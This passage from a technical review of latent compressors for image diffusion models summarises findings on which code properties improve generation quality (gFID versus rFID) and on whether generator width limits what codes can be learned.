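In *What Matters for Diffusion-Friendly Latent Manifold?*, Yue, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the number of channels fixed and varied three properties of the codes. Generation improved when codes preserved the spatial layout of the image, when small changes to a code produced small changes in the picture, and when images with similar content had similar codes. All three properties tracked gFID more closely than rFID did. A compressor trained to have these properties reached an rFID of 0.26 and a gFID of 1.03, so the same compressor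 can support both good reconstruction and good generation.

The third explanation is that the generator is too small for the code. Zheng and colleagues proved this for generators narrower than the code, but their bound doesn't apply to the 64-channel compressors, whose generators were at least 768 wide. For those compressors, the larger generator reduced the damage but didn't remove it. In GigaTok, the maximum amount of information the code could hold stayed the same, yet codes from larger compressors were harder to learn. Whether a generator is large enough therefore depends on how the code is organized, which would explain why aligning the codes and enlarging the generator both help.
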